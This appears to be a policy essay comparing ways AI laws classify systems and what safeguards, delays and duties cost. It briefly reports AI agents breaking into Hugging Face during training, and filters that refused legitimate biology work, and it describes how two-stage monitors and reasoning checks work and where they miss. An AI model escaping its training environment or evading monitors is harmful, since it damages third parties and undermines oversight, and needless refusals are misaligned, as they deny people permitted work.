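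This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the EU classifies whole fields as high-risk, because software that only reads a form can qualify for the exemption. But the Commission's examples also leave surprising gaps. AI that sets the price of health insurance is high-risk, while AI that decides whether the insurer pays a claim, such as one for an operation, falls outside the insurance category.

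The exemption also depends on how people are supposed to use a tool. In one of the Commission's examples, an official uses AI summaries of medical reports to help decide on healthcare benefits. The summarising tool is exempt because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. If the official reads only the summaries, an omission could decide the case, but the tool would still be exempt because its intended purpose would not change.

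### General-purpose systems in a list of purposes

The same chatbot can rank job applicants, assess a loan and summarise a medical report. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify such a system by how its provider presents it. If the provider describes it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, and the whole system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

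Most large AI companies sell assistants for nearly everything, so this reading could make many of them high-risk. Providers will more likely rewrite their sales materials to exclude hiring, credit and other high-risk uses. Responsibility would then move to the customer, because under the Act, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The original company normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A small employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore have to meet a provider's duties without the information it needs.

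The guidelines are a draft and will not bind courts even when final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026, though Article 6 had set a deadline of 2 February. An earlier study shows why businesses needed this guidance. The German institute appliedAI sorted 106 real company systems under the draft Act and found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it couldn't classify the other 40%. That study predates both the final text and the Commission's examples, which settle many of the common cases. Nobody has yet repeated it on a comparable sample, so the number of systems that are still unclear is unknown.

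There is still time to find out, because most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Two prohibitions on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
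| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Some older systems will remain exempt for longer, because the Act covers systems sold before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

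The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law and reviews the list every year. Alongside the guidelines, it published a report on whether the lists of banned and high-risk systems need updating, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026). Regulators can keep a list current this way, but only if someone notices the new uses.

### South Korea and Colorado

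South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a similar list of "high-impact AI". A system qualifies if it works in a listed field, such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring or lending, and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company that isn't sure whether its system qualifies can ask the science ministry to decide, which should leave fewer systems with unclear status than the EU's reliance on self-assessment. The government also promised not to fine companies for at least a year.

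Colorado's 2024 AI act classed a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The act exempted everyday tools such as spam filters and spell-checkers unless they made such decisions or were a substantial factor in them. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, still regulates AI according to its role in consequential decisions but imposes lighter duties.

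Focusing on decisions rather than listing fields avoids putting special rules on a tool that plans a hospital's cleaning rota just because it is used in a hospital. But someone then has to judge how much a tool contributed to a decision. The Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise got this wrong by counting any small choice on the way to a larger one. The Commission's draft examples are partly open to the same objection. AI that targets job advertisements at particular people on social media is high-risk in the EU, since people who never see a vacancy can't apply for it.

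These three laws classify AI by what it could do to individual applicants, patients and citizens. They are poorly suited to hacking or biological weapons, because no honest provider lists either as an intended purpose. Using AI for such an attack is already a crime, so classifying the attacker's software adds very little.

### Compute and ability

The EU has two thresholds based on the compute used to train a model. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, which brings basic documentation duties, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only a guide, and a model above the threshold may not count as general-purpose if it can do just one narrow task, such as transcribing speech. At 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic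 risk.

In the EU, the legal test is what a model can do. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet that test, but its developer can try to show that it is less dangerous than its size suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its test results, number of users and other evidence. In California and New York, the test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and officials can't add a model below that threshold even if they find it dangerous. The most demanding duties in those states apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state.

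The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In a forecast published that year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. A moving threshold keeps a regulator's workload manageable, but it also releases older models from special rules when someone builds a larger one, even if the older models are as dangerous as before.

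Compute is a weak measure of danger, as o1-mini and later small models have shown. A law could instead apply to any model that shows a specified dangerous ability. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if developers come under regulation only by discovering a danger, they have a reason not to look for it. Governments and the public rely heavily on developers' own research, so this would weaken the evidence available to them.

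This objection is strong against using a model's abilities to decide who must follow the rules at all, but much weaker against using them to decide which models to restrict. If the law already requires a company to test a model, based on something other than the test results, the company can't avoid the restriction by staying ignorant of what the model can do.

### Choosing companies instead of models

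Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks would count toward the threshold. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could use spending on compute instead. They estimate that five to ten American firms were at the frontier in mid-2025.

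They compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve medicines individually because a medicine changes little after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks themselves because a bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. A frontier developer is like a bank because it keeps updating its models and the software around them, and one misaligned model may help build or monitor others.

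Regulating the company also covers risks that no single model creates. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass a test alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Similarly, hundreds of small models running in parallel might achieve what one large model could, although none comes near a compute threshold.

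A spending test would cover some companies that California's revenue test misses. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no revenue yet is exempt from the heaviest duties in SB 53, however powerful its model is. A spending test would apply to it in the first year it spent heavily. The test would also exclude a large retailer that trains one big model on a modest budget, whereas California could treat that retailer as a large frontier developer.

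The inevitable disputes would be about accounting rather than engineering. A company could dispute whether chips it also uses to serve customers count as research, or divide the work among affiliates. Regulators have long experience with such tricks in tax and banking, which is a reason to prefer accounting disputes to ones about synthetic data and failed training runs.

A billion-dollar spending threshold covers the companies at the frontier, which are the most likely to create a new danger. But the cost of building the same ability falls every year, so the threshold misses developers who later reproduce that danger for less. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing requests may spend only a few hundred dollars.

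### AI that vital services depend on

"Essential AI" has no settled legal meaning. It may refer to AI whose failure would disrupt hospitals, banks or power grids. Special rules would then apply because these services depend on the AI, even if it has no dangerous abilities. For example, an ordinary language model would qualify if half of Europe's banks used it to process payments.

Financial law already has a procedure for technology suppliers of this kind. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, European financial supervisors designate a supplier as critical after considering:

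- how far a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important the financial firms that rely on it are;
- whether they rely on it for critical functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

Supervisors can then inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using the service. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was a company that mainly develops AI models. Britain has a similar system, in which the Treasury designates the suppliers.

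Parts of this procedure fit AI models well. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access at once, whatever they used the models for. A designated supplier could have a duty to plan for this, for example by keeping an older version available or helping customers move to another company's model. Officials would also learn from designation who relies on which models, which they would need to know before blocking one.

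DORA suits AI models less well in other respects. Many banks reach AI models through a cloud company that is already on its list of critical providers, so supervisors may see the contract but not how the developer trains or updates the model. A model can also fail while it stays online. An update could make it slightly worse at spotting sepsis without setting off any alarm. It is also hard to say how replaceable a model is, because a programmer can switch to a rival's in an afternoon, while a hospital would first have to repeat its clinical checks. DORA covers only the financial sector, so hospitals would need a separate law.

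The AI Act also contains a small dependence test. Since the Digital Omnibus, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that reduces a power station's fuel bill is therefore a safety component if its failure could put people in danger, but not if the worst outcome is a higher bill. The test applies to one component in one plant, not to a supplier whose failure would affect hundreds of plants at once.

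People's dependence on an AI model is a good reason to regulate its reliability, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the model needs rules on dangerous abilities. It can even be a reason against restricting the model, because the more hospitals rely on it, the more harm an order to shut it down would do. A company that expects such an order therefore has an incentive to make itself indispensable first.

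### AI too valuable to limit

People also call AI essential when they mean it is too valuable to lose, and they use the label to argue for fewer rules. The usual examples are tools that find new drugs or repair software. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against the dangerous ones.

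Supporters of capability limits already allow for this through the exemptions in MIRI's draft treaty and Aguirre's plan. Kapoor and Narayanan reject limits but favour stronger defences. All of them could support public funding for AI that screens DNA orders or patches hospital software.

Exemptions are harder to design than subsidies, because a system's purpose doesn't limit its abilities. Suppose a laboratory is allowed to train above a compute ceiling in order to design vaccines. A model capable of that may also be able to work out how to make a virus more contagious. Anthropic's Mythos raises the same problem in software. An exemption that specifies only the good purpose would also permit the dangerous ability.

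A better exemption would depend on the system. It could require the developer to show that a narrower or weaker model can't deliver the benefit, and that tests of the finished model find no dangerous skill beyond what the task requires. If the benefit can't be separated from a dangerous skill, limiting access makes more sense than an exemption, since vetted vaccine researchers could then use the tool without the developer publishing it. Many of these products are valuable, but developers tend to believe that of their own regardless, so an independent body should make the decision.

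A single model can be essential in both senses. A system that runs emergency departments across a country would need stricter rules because patients depend on it, but its owner would ask for looser ones because it saves lives. If a statute just says "essential AI" without defining it, supporters of either stricter or looser rules could cite it.

### Five systems under each test

The table applies the tests to five imaginary but realistic systems. "By use" refers to the EU's high-risk list, and "by company" to Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

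| System | By use | By compute | By ability | By company | By dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | No | Only if a frontier developer makes it | Rarely |
| CV screener that ranks applicants | Yes | Only the model underneath, if large | No | Usually no | No, recruiters can read CVs |
| Hospital triage tool | Yes | Only the model underneath, if large | No | Usually no | Yes, if many hospitals lack a fallback |
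| Frontier coding agent | Depends on how the provider presents it | Probably yes | Yes, if tests find strong hacking skills | Yes | Yes, if vital services rely on it |
| Small model with strong hacking skills | No | No | Yes, if somebody tests it | Probably no | No |

Spam filters are the easy case, because a sensible test should leave low-risk systems alone. The European Commission's *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* says that most AI systems pose limited to no risk. The company test comes closest to wrongly covering spam filters, since a frontier developer may also make them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan aim their rules at the company's frontier work.

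The triage tool shows that a label alone doesn't settle which rules apply or when. If the tool ranks emergency patients without assessing them clinically, it falls under Annex III, and the rules apply from December 2027. If it also helps diagnose them, it is probably a medical device, and the AI Act's rules for regulated products apply from August 2028. The Act therefore covers the diagnostic version later, although medical device law already applies to it. Software for booking routine hospital appointments isn't high-risk.

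The EU's list can correctly classify the coding agent as high-risk, but for a reason unrelated to its hacking skills. If its provider advertises it for any task on a computer, the draft guidelines would make it high-risk because an employer could use it to rank job applicants. If the provider sells it strictly for programming, it is no longer high-risk, even though it can hack just as well. The duties on general-purpose models, which do address hacking, still apply to the model inside it. A "not high-risk" label in the EU is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

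Only the test for ability would identify the small hacking model, and only if somebody runs it. The Commission could designate the model if it is general-purpose, but a model trained only for hacking might not be. Ordinary duties on frontier companies won't apply to its developer. Government institutes can test such models once their weights are public, as NIST did with Kimi K3, and warn people who run vulnerable systems, but by then it is too late to restrict the models.

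A narrow duty on developers of every size might help. Anyone who learns that a model can break into well-protected systems without human guidance would have to tell a government testing body before publishing the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning applies here too, since a small developer could avoid the duty by not testing. Free, confidential testing by an institute such as Britain's AISI would make it easier for developers to find out what their models can do, and a penalty for ignoring obvious signs would discourage them from staying ignorant. Neither would stop a developer who wants to help criminals. Against that developer, a criminal law on supplying hacking tools is probably more useful than any classification of AI.

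## What limits and duties cost, and who pays

Someone has to pay for the tests, safeguards or delays that an AI law requires. Opponents of capability limits argue that they would make AI much more expensive to develop. A company would have to remove a forbidden ability from its model or abandon the model, they say. Chips worth billions of dollars would lose value while officials decided. Investors would want a higher return on a product that the government might ban. Customers would eventually pay these costs, and some would wait longer for a medicine.

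This argument combines five costs, and developers would face most of them under duties too.

| Cost | Under a capability limit | Under developer duties |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or guarding an ability | Yes, if this makes the model legal | Yes, where the law requires safeguards |
| Idle equipment | During any wait or stop | Only while tests or repairs hold up work |
| Forgone scale | Yes | No |
| Lost sales | Yes | Some, when filters refuse honest customers |
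| Legal uncertainty | Yes, though less with a numerical ceiling | Yes, especially if the standard is vague |

Only limits make companies forgo larger training runs. A company barred from a $1 billion run keeps the $1 billion, so the forgone run isn't really a development cost. Society loses whatever the model would have been worth, which could be far more, but that loss won't appear in anyone's accounts. Duties have their own costs, in staff time, reports and auditors.

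### Removing an ability

A developer can try to keep a model from learning something by leaving it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology related to weapons. A program searched each document for blocklisted terms and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. In the full version, a classifier (a small AI model that sorts text) then read the rest. This version used about 0.83% as much compute as training. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $7,000 at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

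They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Those trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of the dangerous subject than a model trained on everything, and did about as well on tests of unrelated subjects. The missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with 300 million tokens of further training. Filtering should take an even smaller share of the compute for a larger model, because the classifier's compute depends only on the amount of text, while training compute also rises with the size of the model.

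Filtering whole documents out of training data is crude, since a useful biology paper may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep the rest of biology. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, filtering tokens set back medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with only about a 30-fold cut for filtering whole documents. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

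The largest model did no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but showed no noticeable decline in other subjects. The removal worked technically, but a doctor would have no use for such a model. The main drawback of removing an ability is therefore that people can't use it for legitimate work. Few people need to know how to make a virus more contagious, so the loss there is small, but for medicine it is enormous. Neither experiment measured what would be lost by removing hacking skill, which may be hard to separate from programming skill.

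It is also unclear how well these results carry over to frontier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Developers often don't disclose how much data they filter or how much compute this takes. Researchers also don't know whether a model can learn a dangerous ability from harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filters make mistakes, can lower the quality of the data, and must handle text in many languages. Filtering probably needs little compute at the frontier too, but nobody outside the companies can say how much it lowers quality.

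### Guarding an ability

A developer can also leave the ability in the model and screen how customers use it. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* check both requests and answers, and they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a more robust system that adds about 1% to compute.

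Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how the large developers screen traffic, a detector that costs very little to run reads Claude's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive check. Google DeepMind's version sends about 8% of traffic to a larger model. This is more accurate than running the larger model on all traffic and costs about a fiftieth as much. The design's weakness is that anything the first check misses never reaches the second.

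Monitoring an AI agent costs far more than screening a chatbot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covers. A chatbot filter mainly has to recognise a forbidden subject, whereas OpenAI's monitor has to judge whether a long series of individually ordinary actions amounts to a break-in. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended monitoring to all customer use that involves tools, which it said came "with significant compute cost". If customers move from chatbots to agents, the average cost of safeguards may rise even while each filter gets cheaper.

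Written reasoning was one of the few sources investigators could use to reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A duty to keep models' reasoning readable for monitoring could also discourage designs that need less compute. Astra reportedly uses one such design, called a looped Transformer. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy it and end up with models whose reasoning is harder to follow.

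### Who pays when a filter is too strict

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions redirected to a weaker model. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the redirect, so the average customer lost very little.

The safeguards made Fable much less useful to scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they cut its score on a graduate-level science test from 93% to 56%, dropping it from second place to 94th. On a broader test of agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0% when the diverted tasks were included, so an average over all customers would hide almost all of the loss to scientists.

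According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company did this to avoid delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August a better classifier cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, which helped doctors and students most. The model still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so drug developers need special access to a less restricted model for professional research.

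Researchers who build AI had a similar complaint. Fable also had safeguards against its use in developing frontier models, and at first users couldn't see when these were active. After open-source researchers and some safety experts protested, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Strict filters also cost the company business. Joseph Perla, who runs a service that directs requests to different models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

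Anthropic chose these safeguards itself, so customers who were wrongly blocked could switch to a competitor. If a law imposed the same filters on every developer, Anthropic would lose less business, but a biologist who was wrongly blocked could not avoid the filters by switching. Legislators should therefore be more careful about false alarms than a single company needs to be.

### Idle chips and forgone scale

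*A hypothetical delay.* A developer owns a $10 billion cluster of chips and writes it off over four years, or $2.5 billion a year. A rule makes the developer wait 75 days, the middle of the range Amodei proposed. If the cluster stands idle throughout, the wait costs:

$2.5 billion × 75 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.51 billion

If the developer instead uses the chips to serve customers, and this earns 90% of what the planned research use was worth, the wait costs about $51 million. This assumes the research use was worth just enough to cover the write-off. Amodei's waiting period would allow the developer to serve customers with the chips, but an order to switch them off would not.

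The estimate leaves out the profit the developer would lose if its next model arrived 75 days late, which could easily exceed the cost of the chips. Some of that profit would go to a rival unless the rival also had to wait. Customers who buy from the rival lose little, so society's loss is smaller than the developer's.

OpenAI's slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face delayed some work more than other work. The company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually restored this work. On 18 August, after the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, many projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.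 Two completely idle weeks on the hypothetical cluster would cost about $96 million. OpenAI would have lost less per dollar of equipment, because it kept running smaller experiments and serving customers.

The cost of forgoing larger training runs is harder to estimate. Under the formula from Gundlach and colleagues, a run of 10^27 FLOP reaches a loss of about 1.77, and a run a tenth of that size reaches 1.80. Nobody can tell from the formula whether this small difference separates a model that can design a drug from one that can't. Companies keep paying for larger runs, which suggests that they expect the extra ability to be worth a lot.

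A ceiling also moves some costs from training to use, because a developer that makes up for a smaller model by letting it think longer pays more for every answer. A hospital with a few difficult cases could probably afford that, but a company that processes millions of routine documents might find the better results too expensive.

### Fixed costs and company size

Suppose two developers each pay $20 million a year for an independent audit. One has revenue of $500 million, the level at which the heavier state duties begin, and spends 4% of it on the audit. The other has revenue of $50 billion and spends 0.04%.

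Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture draws on this hundredfold difference. The example exaggerates it somewhat, because auditors would probably charge a smaller company less, but much of the work is the same for a company of any size. A levy would largely solve the problem. If an agency hired both auditors and recovered the $40 million in proportion to revenue, each company would pay about 0.08% of its revenue, or roughly $400,000 for the smaller one and $39.6 million for the larger.

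Some duties are inexpensive. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that frontier developers release a small model trained the same way as each large one, so that outside researchers can study it. They work at Martian, an AI start-up, and estimate the direct cost at $92,759, of which about $70,000 is for training. That is roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a large model. The estimate covers computing and hosting, but not the staff needed to check whether the small model is safe to publish, or the value of anything rivals learn from it.

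The added cost of a duty also depends on what companies already do. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared several companies' published safety frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice and found that they overlap a great deal. A developer that already tests its models and writes up the results pays mainly for reporting and legal advice. The law adds much more to the costs of developers that have been skipping the tests, but they are the ones legislators most want to change.

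### The disputed price of the AI Act

The best-known estimate of what AI regulation costs comes from *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 paper by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the EU's draft AI Act. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. He calculated that a small business with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

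Mueller started from a study for the European Commission led by CEPS, a research institute in Brussels. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected to how he had used the study. It explained that compliance would raise the cost of a high-risk system by up to 17% if its maker did not already meet any of the law's requirements. Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, whereas CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that many companies already met some of the requirements.

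Mueller's total depends heavily on the share of systems that are high-risk. The table rescales it using the share CEPS assumed and the results of the appliedAI study, which found 18% of its systems high-risk and couldn't classify another 40%.

| Share of AI spending on high-risk systems | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100% | €31 billion |
| 58%, if every unclear system counts | €18 billion |
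| 18%, if no unclear system counts | €5.6 billion |
| 10%, CEPS's assumption | €3.1 billion |

All four figures are still too high to the extent that companies already comply. The appliedAI percentages are also shares of systems, not of money, so the middle two rows are only rough guides.

The two sides also disagreed about quality management, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it makes its products. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller had included this cost, but Commission staff said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that they had left it out because most companies that make AI already have such a system. The Commission is probably right about manufacturers of medical devices, who needed these procedures anyway, but Mueller's figure seems closer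 for a small start-up that sells hiring software. The Commission called his overall estimate "flawed", according to Tech Monitor, but he stood by it.

Newer estimates still leave the cost of the AI Act uncertain. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE puts compliance with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, a figure it published while arguing for a postponement. It also puts compliance with EU cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year. In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the European Commission expects the Digital Omnibus to save businesses about €1.3 billion a year, plus a one-time saving of €1 billion. Those savings come from the whole package, including changes to cookie banners and data protection, so they don't show what the AI Act costs.

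These figures are also of little use for estimating costs for frontier models. The 2021 estimates came before legislators added duties for general-purpose models to the Act. Most of the high-risk rules still don't apply, so nobody can yet compare the forecasts with actual spending.

Uncertainty about the rules has also burdened companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports delays in publishing the standards for high-risk AI. A business that made hiring software therefore had to prepare without knowing exactly what compliance required, and then saw the deadline postponed. Capability limits can create similar uncertainty if officials improvise them. The June 2026 order, for example, led Anthropic to suspend two models and apologise to its customers. A published compute ceiling, whatever its other faults, would be more predictable than delayed standards or improvised limits.

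### What privacy law did to apps

Economists have had longer to study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

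Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The fall in new apps probably matters more, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so launching fewer of them also reduces the number of successful ones. Janssen and colleagues modeled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch one. They compared the long-run market with and without the GDPR, and found that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

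These effects are large but less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The law affected apps worldwide, so the study had no unaffected apps to compare them with, and other changes at Google's store may explain part of the drop. The study also didn't estimate the value of better privacy, so it measures the law's cost but not its benefit.

The GDPR applies to a student with one app as well as to Google. Laws such as SB 53 reserve their main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford a compliance department, so these laws are unlikely to cause a similar collapse in new products. The app study is a more serious warning about rules that reach small firms, such as the EU's high-risk list or the Texas bill on consequential decisions. It is also relevant to proposals to extend duties to every developer of an open-weight model.

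### Chip controls

American controls on chip exports are the closest thing to a real test of a compute ceiling, because they restrict an input to AI and leave buyers to do what they can with the chips they can still get. After the United States barred sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the barred chips did. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

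The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes some of the extra work. Engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, which left fewer for computing. The final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been.

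American suppliers also bore costs. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025, after Washington began requiring licences for the H20, another chip designed for Chinese customers.

The controls probably made frontier AI more expensive to develop in China, but they also gave developers there a reason to find methods that need less compute. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so developers elsewhere could use them for free. A compute ceiling might likewise lead restricted companies to pay for research that makes the ceiling less effective. It is hard to tell how strong the controls' effect was, because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. The gap of several months between Chinese and American models also reflects differences in money, talent and data.

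### Weakened encryption

In the 1990s the United States generally let companies export encryption software only if it used short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used computers at his institute to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took eight days.

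Under US export controls on encryption, software companies had to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, or sell the weak one everywhere. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the controls had therefore also reduced the supply of strong encryption within the United States. Foreign customers got worse security, and American companies lost sales to foreign rivals that didn't face these limits.

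The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but many servers continued to support the weak modes so that old software could still connect. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker on the network could make modern browsers and servers use one of these modes. After a week of preparation, the attacker could break a connection in about a minute. This endangered visitors to 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular, including people who had never used export software.

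The encryption precedent counts most against rules that require a deliberately weaker product. A coding model without information about attacks might write less secure software, which could stay in use long after the rule ended. The comparison is weaker for access limits, because vetted defenders get the full model. It does not hold for abilities that mainly help attackers, such as giving instructions for making a virus, because strong encryption protected almost everyone who used it.

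### When slowing down is the purpose

People who think AI is advancing too fast value a delay because it gives researchers time to test models, repair software and learn to control more capable systems. They would weigh that time against the $0.51 billion in the hypothetical example. If going ahead without the delay carries a small chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a 75-day wait would have to lower that chance by about 0.05 percentage points to cover the cost of the idle chips. If researchers learn nothing during the wait, the money is spent with very little reduction in risk.

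This reply justifies some costs much better than others. Leaving a cluster idle at least gains time. Filling out a form that no official reads doesn't, nor does a year of doubt about which rules apply, so even someone who wants a slowdown should want to cut those costs. Cheap filters, by contrast, reduce a particular danger without slowing development at all.

Delay also hurts people who have no say in it. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and a drug that arrives late can't help patients who have already died. Both supporters and opponents of a slowdown have to weigh these deaths against the deaths a catastrophe would cause, multiplied by its probability.

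A company's compliance costs also overstate the cost to society when they replace losses that fell on somebody else. Before July 2026, OpenAI didn't monitor all the training in which its models used tools. This saved some compute, but Hugging Face bore part of the consequences when the agents broke in. Much of what OpenAI now spends on monitoring and isolation goes toward preventing such accidents. A law requiring that spending moves the cost from the victims to the company that can prevent the harm, rather than creating a new one.

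### A price or a limit

Economists call harm to outsiders an external cost, and governments can reduce it in two ways. They can put a price on the dangerous activity, through a tax or liability for damage, and let each company decide how much of it to do. Or they can set the amount directly, as a capability limit does. If officials knew exactly what precautions cost, the two methods could produce the same result.

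They don't know, and Martin Weitzman worked out what follows in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If officials fix the amount of precaution and it proves unexpectedly expensive, companies have to buy it anyway. If officials fix a price, companies cut back on precaution when it is expensive, and outsiders face more risk. Weitzman compared the average losses from these two mistakes:

Δ = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

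Here Δ is the expected advantage of a price over a quantity limit, and σ² measures how uncertain officials are about the cost of precaution. As companies take more precaution, the cost of each additional unit rises at rate c and its benefit falls at rate b. A large b means that each further cut in precaution adds much more danger than the last.

A price is better than a limit when c is larger than b, and worse when b is larger. If σ² is 4 and c is 1, for example, the price is better by 1 when b is 0.5 and worse by 4 when b is 3. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice more important but doesn't change which method is better. The formula assumes that both slopes are constant and that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about harm.

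The case for a price applies well to mistakes by a medical chatbot. Each extra error does roughly as much harm as the one before, so b is small, and liability lets the company find the cheapest improvements. But if a model is close to being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, slightly less precaution might make almost no difference, or it might let thousands of people build one. b is very large near such a threshold, which makes Weitzman's result one of the best economic arguments for a capability limit.

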